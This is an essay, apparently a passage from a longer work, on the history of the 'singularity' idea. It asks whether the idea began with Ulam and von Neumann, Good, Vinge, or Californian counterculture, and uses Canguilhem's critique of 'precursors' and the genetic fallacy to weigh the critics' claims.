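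Ulam's sentence is weaker evidence against a claim about the origin of the idea. It refutes the view that Californians were the first to imagine technology ending human affairs as we know them, although Henry Adams had imagined this half a century earlier. But most critics mean the belief that machines will surpass people and then keep improving themselves. Ulam's sentence does not mention machines, so it is not evidence of where that belief came from. Defenders of the singularity would have a better case if they talked less about von Neumann and more about Good, who had the argument in print by 1959.

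Vinge's own reading was not especially Californian either. In *The Singularity*, a copy of the NASA paper with annotated sources, Vinge (1993) lists four works behind his remark that recognition of "the cataclysm" spread from the 1960s to the 1980s. Two are his own, one is a story by the American writer Greg Bear, and the fourth is *The Tale of the Big Computer*, which the Swedish physicist Hannes Alfvén published in Swedish under a pen name in 1966.

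### The movement and its appeal

Ulam's sentence has almost no bearing on who built the movement. A movement needs people who meet, publish and raise money, and nobody has found a founder who started from the 1958 memoir. An earlier origin also does not weaken the historian W. Patrick McCray's account. *Silicon Valley's Bonfire of the Vainglorious* (McCray, 2017) begins in Britain in 1929 with the crystallographer J. D. Bernal, who imagined people settling in space, replacing their organs with machines and preserving their memories electronically. Interest in such ideas stayed low until the late 1980s, when what McCray calls a "small but creative cohort" in coastal California took them up. Bernal had hoped to benefit society as a whole, but in McCray's view the Californians mainly wanted to perfect themselves. McCray already traces the ideas to Britain and the movement to California, so he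 could add two mathematicians in the 1950s without changing his argument.

Stewart Brand founded the *Whole Earth Catalog* and later became an influential writer on computers in the San Francisco Bay Area. In *The Singularity*, a chapter of a 1999 book, he reports that a good many people were using Vinge's term as shorthand for the acceleration of technology. Some enthusiasts had even agreed on a date for what they called the "techno-rapture", 2035, give or take a few years. Brand names Vinge as the man who applied the metaphor to human events, and does not mention Ulam or von Neumann. Institutions that grew up around such interests also turned to Vinge, whose list of talks in *Miscellaneous nonfiction, and a bibliography* includes one in 2007 for the Long Now Foundation, which Brand helped to found, and one in 2012 at Singularity University.

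The sentence explains even less about why technology firms like the idea, which is a question about people today. Brand wrote that when people think nobody can know anything about the world a few decades ahead, they start to admire speed, and conduct they might once have called reckless becomes "swift and decisive action". That attitude is useful to a company that wants to build something before its rivals do. Barbrook and Cameron described another attraction in 1995. People who believe that technology and free markets will determine the future anyway can dismiss political debate about it as pointless.

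Farrell looks to older stories to explain the appeal. In Programmable Mutter's *We need to escape the Gernsback Continuum*, he describes Hugo Gernsback, who founded the science-fiction magazine *Amazing Stories*. Gernsback also published *Technocracy Review*, a short-lived magazine about a Depression-era movement that wanted to put engineers in charge of industry. In both the fiction and the politics, engineers take over and technology removes every limit. Farrell finds the same story in the speeches of today's technology leaders. He quotes Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, who expects an era of "radical abundance" to begin in 2030, in which people colonise the galaxy.

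These explanations are plausible, but they are based only on reading what people write. None of these writers measured how much belief in the singularity changes what a company does, and a company with competitors has commercial reasons to hurry anyway.

Von Neumann's 1955 essay gives the critics some support. He too thought that nobody could stop technology, but he concluded that people needed patience. If the same premise leads to patience in one setting and haste in another, the setting probably explains the difference. His example contradicts only critics who say that nobody outside California would have found the idea plausible.

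### Precursors and causes

Critics can also reply that Ulam's sentence, however early, played no part in producing what they are criticising. Georges Canguilhem, a French philosopher and historian of science, was suspicious of precursors. In *A Vital Rationalist*, a selection of his writings, he borrows the phrase "the precursor virus" for historians' habit of looking for them. His best example is Aristarchus of Samos, who proposed that the Earth goes round the Sun some eighteen centuries before Copernicus. Canguilhem denies that this made Aristarchus a precursor of Copernicus, "even if Copernicus invoked his authority". The two men made the same statement but used it differently, since Copernicus was trying to build a rational system and criticised all earlier astronomers for not having one.

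Canguilhem says historians should claim that one person anticipated another only if they can show that both were trying to answer the same questions, for the same reasons and with the same concepts. He also warns them not to assume that a word keeps its meaning because it stays in use. By this standard, Ulam did not anticipate Vinge. Ulam was recalling a friend's conversation, while Vinge was asking what would follow from building a mind better than ours. They also used different concepts, since Ulam's adjective, "essential", comes from complex analysis and Vinge was thinking of a black hole.

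The condition is probably too strict for general use, because hardly any two thinkers would satisfy it. Even Good and Vinge differ, since Good hoped that the first ultraintelligent machine would be docile and Vinge thought that confining one was impractical. Yet Vinge clearly owed Good something, because he quoted Good's definition and built on it. The historian Alexandre Koyré, whom Canguilhem quotes to support his own view, allowed that an idea can be born in one mind and mature in another. A looser rule would be enough for this dispute, under which a resemblance shows influence only if there is also evidence that the later person used the earlier work.

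One way to apply this rule is to ask how the 1993 paper would differ if Ulam had never written his memoir. Vinge quotes the sentence once, after explaining his four routes to superhuman intelligence, predicting a date from the trend in computer hardware, and stating that superhuman minds would create still better ones. None of this depends on Ulam, and neither does the word "singularity" if Vinge coined it independently, as he probably did. The paper would lose its evidence that somebody anticipated the singularity in the 1950s, and the contrast between von Neumann's "normal progress" and Vinge's superhuman minds.

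Even the contrast could survive, because Vinge could still set himself against Gunther Stent, a molecular biologist who predicted an end to progress in *The Coming of the Golden Age* (1969). Vinge cites Stent when he says he would expect a glut of technical riches without superhuman intelligence, and again when he describes what would happen if no machine ever "wakes up". Taking Good out would do much more damage, because Vinge returns to Good's ultraintelligent machine when he argues that nobody could confine one, and to Good's rule about treating inferiors well when he discusses ethics after the singularity.

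The idea's reputation would have changed much more than the argument. Kurzweil could not have credited von Neumann with seeing the singularity, and reference works would not name von Neumann as the first to use the word. Vinge invoked von Neumann somewhat as Copernicus invoked Aristarchus, and later writers mistook the tribute for evidence that Vinge's idea came from von Neumann.

Canguilhem also shows what people gain by choosing an intellectual ancestor. In 1858 A. L. Jeitteles, a professor at Olmütz, declared George Prochaska, a neglected physiologist from the Czech lands, the true founder of the theory of reflexes, and linked the claim to Czech national pride. Emil Du Bois-Reymond, a leading physiologist in Berlin, answered the same year that Descartes had described reflex movement correctly about a century and a half before Prochaska. Canguilhem thinks that Du Bois-Reymond wanted to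 protect the reputation of his teacher, Johannes Müller, and perhaps also to discredit a school of biologists he considered too metaphysical. Descartes suited him because Descartes had treated the body as a machine.

The idea of the singularity looks profound if it begins with von Neumann, fanciful if it begins with a science-fiction writer, and sinister if it begins with Victorian eugenics, and people in the dispute choose its ancestors accordingly. Critics who object that von Neumann did not cause the modern belief therefore have to apply the same test to the ancestors they propose. Gebru and Torres can meet it for the movement, because they name people and organisations that connect Julian Huxley's generation with the Extropians. Farrell shows only a resemblance to Saint-Simon's religion of science, though he does not claim more.

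### The nuclear weapons state

Critics could reply more boldly by accepting the earlier origin and arguing that it strengthens their case. Von Neumann served on the Atomic Energy Commission, which was responsible for America's nuclear weapons. In the draft that Oppenheimer and Ulam discussed, Ulam writes that when von Neumann took the post in 1954, he gave up every other commitment except chairing the committee on intercontinental missiles. If the idea began with him and Ulam, a designer of the hydrogen bomb, a critic could say that it came out of the cold-war weapons state, where people really were building something that might end human affairs as we know them, and each side kept going because the other might get there first. Vinge cited the same kind of competition as his reason for thinking that no government could stop the singularity.

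This reply works for the 1955 essay, in which most of the evidence is military. It works less well for Ulam's sentence, because the conversation may have taken place before either man had worked on a bomb. Also, a critic who has just argued that Ulam's sentence did not cause the modern belief cannot use that sentence to give the belief a nuclear origin. The critic needs another way to connect the weapons laboratories with the people who now expect a singularity.

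Fred Turner's 2006 history, *From Counterculture to Cyberculture*, starts from a puzzle. In 1964, students protesting at Berkeley hung punched computer cards round their necks as symbols of a bureaucracy that treated them as data. Thirty years later, people were describing networked computers as tools of personal freedom. Turner thinks that part of the counterculture had admired the products of military research all along, whereas the usual explanation is that business took over the ideals of the 1960s.

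He argues that scientists, soldiers and engineers worked together with little regard for rank or discipline in the laboratories of the Second World War and the cold war, which produced nuclear weapons and computers. There they learned to describe machines, organisms and societies as systems that process information. The late-night speculation that surprised Ulam at wartime Los Alamos fits this description well. Norbert Wiener and others explained this way of thinking in books, which young people who rejected the army read in their communes. Brand, who moved easily between scientists, artists and communes, brought these groups together in the *Whole Earth Catalog* and then in the WELL, an early online community he started in 1985. He and his associates also helped to create the magazine *Wired* in 1993.

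The same circle gave Vinge's paper a much wider readership. In an introduction to *Technological Singularity*, Brand wrote that the idea had "haunted" him since he read Vinge's novel *Marooned in Realtime*. Brand was guest editor of one issue of the *Whole Earth Review*, the quarterly that grew out of his catalogue, while its regular editor finished a book (Whole Earth Review, autumn 1993). He asked Vinge to contribute. Vinge replied that he had just given a paper on the subject, and later sent a revised version, which filled eight pages of the winter issue. It included Ulam's sentence, so a remark from the world of Princeton and Los Alamos reached a readership with roots in the communes within a year of Vinge's talk.

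Ideas also went the other way. Brand's 1999 chapter reproduces a slide that Tom McKendree made in 1994 at Hughes Aircraft, a Californian defence company, for discussions about military contracts. It shows a series of technologies, each more powerful than the last and each replaced sooner. If each lasted half as long as the one before, the curve would have a true finite-time singularity. The slide shows a military contractor using the idea soon after Brand's readers met it, though one slide is weak evidence about a whole industry.

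Turner's history makes it hard to treat the weapons laboratories and the Californian futurists as unconnected, but it does not show that the idea of the singularity passed from one to the other. Turner is explaining how computers came to stand for freedom, and people can share a style of work and a vocabulary without sharing a prediction. Brand says he got the idea from a novel.

### A University of California letterhead

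Ulam told Oppenheimer about the draft of his memoir in a letter on paper headed "University of California, Los Alamos Scientific Laboratory". This counts against the objection to the critics, which depends on von Neumann and Ulam having had no tie to California.

The heading is accurate. The University of California agreed in 1943 to manage Los Alamos for the federal government, according to its *UC National Laboratories*. It still managed the laboratory more than sixty years later, under a contract that nobody else had been allowed to bid for, as the Los Angeles Times' *UC Moves Toward Bid to Keep Role at Los Alamos* explains. Since 2006 it has helped manage the laboratory only as a member of two successive companies. Oppenheimer was a Berkeley physicist when he led the wartime laboratory, so in a sense a University of California employee was writing to a former colleague.

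This is a very weak cultural tie. The laboratory is in New Mexico, and the fact sheet *UC and LANL Fact* says that the university ran it "despite knowing little about its purpose" until wartime secrecy ended. Von Neumann's 1948 lecture on automata in Pasadena and Good's talk in Los Angeles in the early 1960s are similar cases. Scientists travelled, and the federal government paid for research all over the country. None of this put Ulam in touch with the counterculture, which did not yet exist. These connections do mean that the people involved can't be divided by region into sober Eastern mathematicians and Western dreamers.

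Barbrook and Cameron describe the West Coast as a product of massive state intervention, including billions of dollars of government spending there on aircraft, missiles, electronics and nuclear bombs. They write that Americans have always had state planning, but "prefer to call it the defence budget". They say the Californian ideology originated in California, but their argument doesn't require its ingredients to be local, and one of them, cybernetics, was not. Ulam's sentence could be at most another ingredient from elsewhere, and an ingredient from a government laboratory would support their point about public money.

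Their essay, however, does not discuss Vinge, and it mentions the Extropians only once, as a "cult" whose philosophy European artists had begun to copy. Barbrook told Schneider (2023) that he and Cameron wrote it to promote a master's course in London, were too busy to do their own research in the Bay Area, and relied on books, magazines and the internet. David Hudson accepted much of the essay but objected that it treated *Wired* as the voice of an entire industry that held many different views. Schneider (2025), in *Thirty Years On, the Californian Ideology Is Alive and Well*, still finds the essay useful for understanding why the heads of technology companies stood behind Donald Trump at his inauguration. It may well be a good guide to the politics of those companies, but critics cannot use it to show where the singularity came from.

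### Where a belief came from and whether it is true

Even if a critic showed that everyone who now expects a singularity took the belief from a Californian magazine, that would not show that the belief is false. The genetic fallacy is the mistake of judging whether a belief is true by how people came to hold it. August Kekulé said that he thought of the ring structure of benzene while dozing by the fire, when he saw a snake seize its own tail. Such a vision is an unreliable guide to chemistry, but chemists accepted the ring because it explained how benzene behaves.

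The origin of a claim matters when people are asked to take somebody's word for it. If a chief executive who needs investors announces that the singularity has arrived, his motive is a good reason to give the announcement less weight, but not a reason to believe the opposite. Good's argument does not depend on his motives, because anyone can inspect it. Even if Good had been a eugenicist or a salesman, that would not affect whether each improvement in machine design makes the next one harder.

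Canguilhem makes a related complaint about historians who explain science entirely by its surroundings. He writes that they leave out its claims to be true, and so miss what makes it science. His own account of Herbert Spencer considers both. Spencer, a Victorian philosopher, took the principle from embryology that development goes from the simple to the complex, and turned it into a law of progress for everything from the solar system to human society. Canguilhem explains that this law justified free enterprise and answered the demands of workers, but he also rejects it because the laws of embryology do not hold outside embryology. A critic could likewise point out whose interests are served by extending Moore's law from computer chips to the whole of civilisation, but only an argument that the law does not hold beyond chips would count against the forecast.

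The fallacy is just as tempting for people who quote von Neumann in the singularity's favour. His genius is a reason to listen to him, but several of his forecasts were wrong. He at least gave reasons in the 1955 essay that other people could examine, whereas none survive for the remark about a singularity, if he made it.
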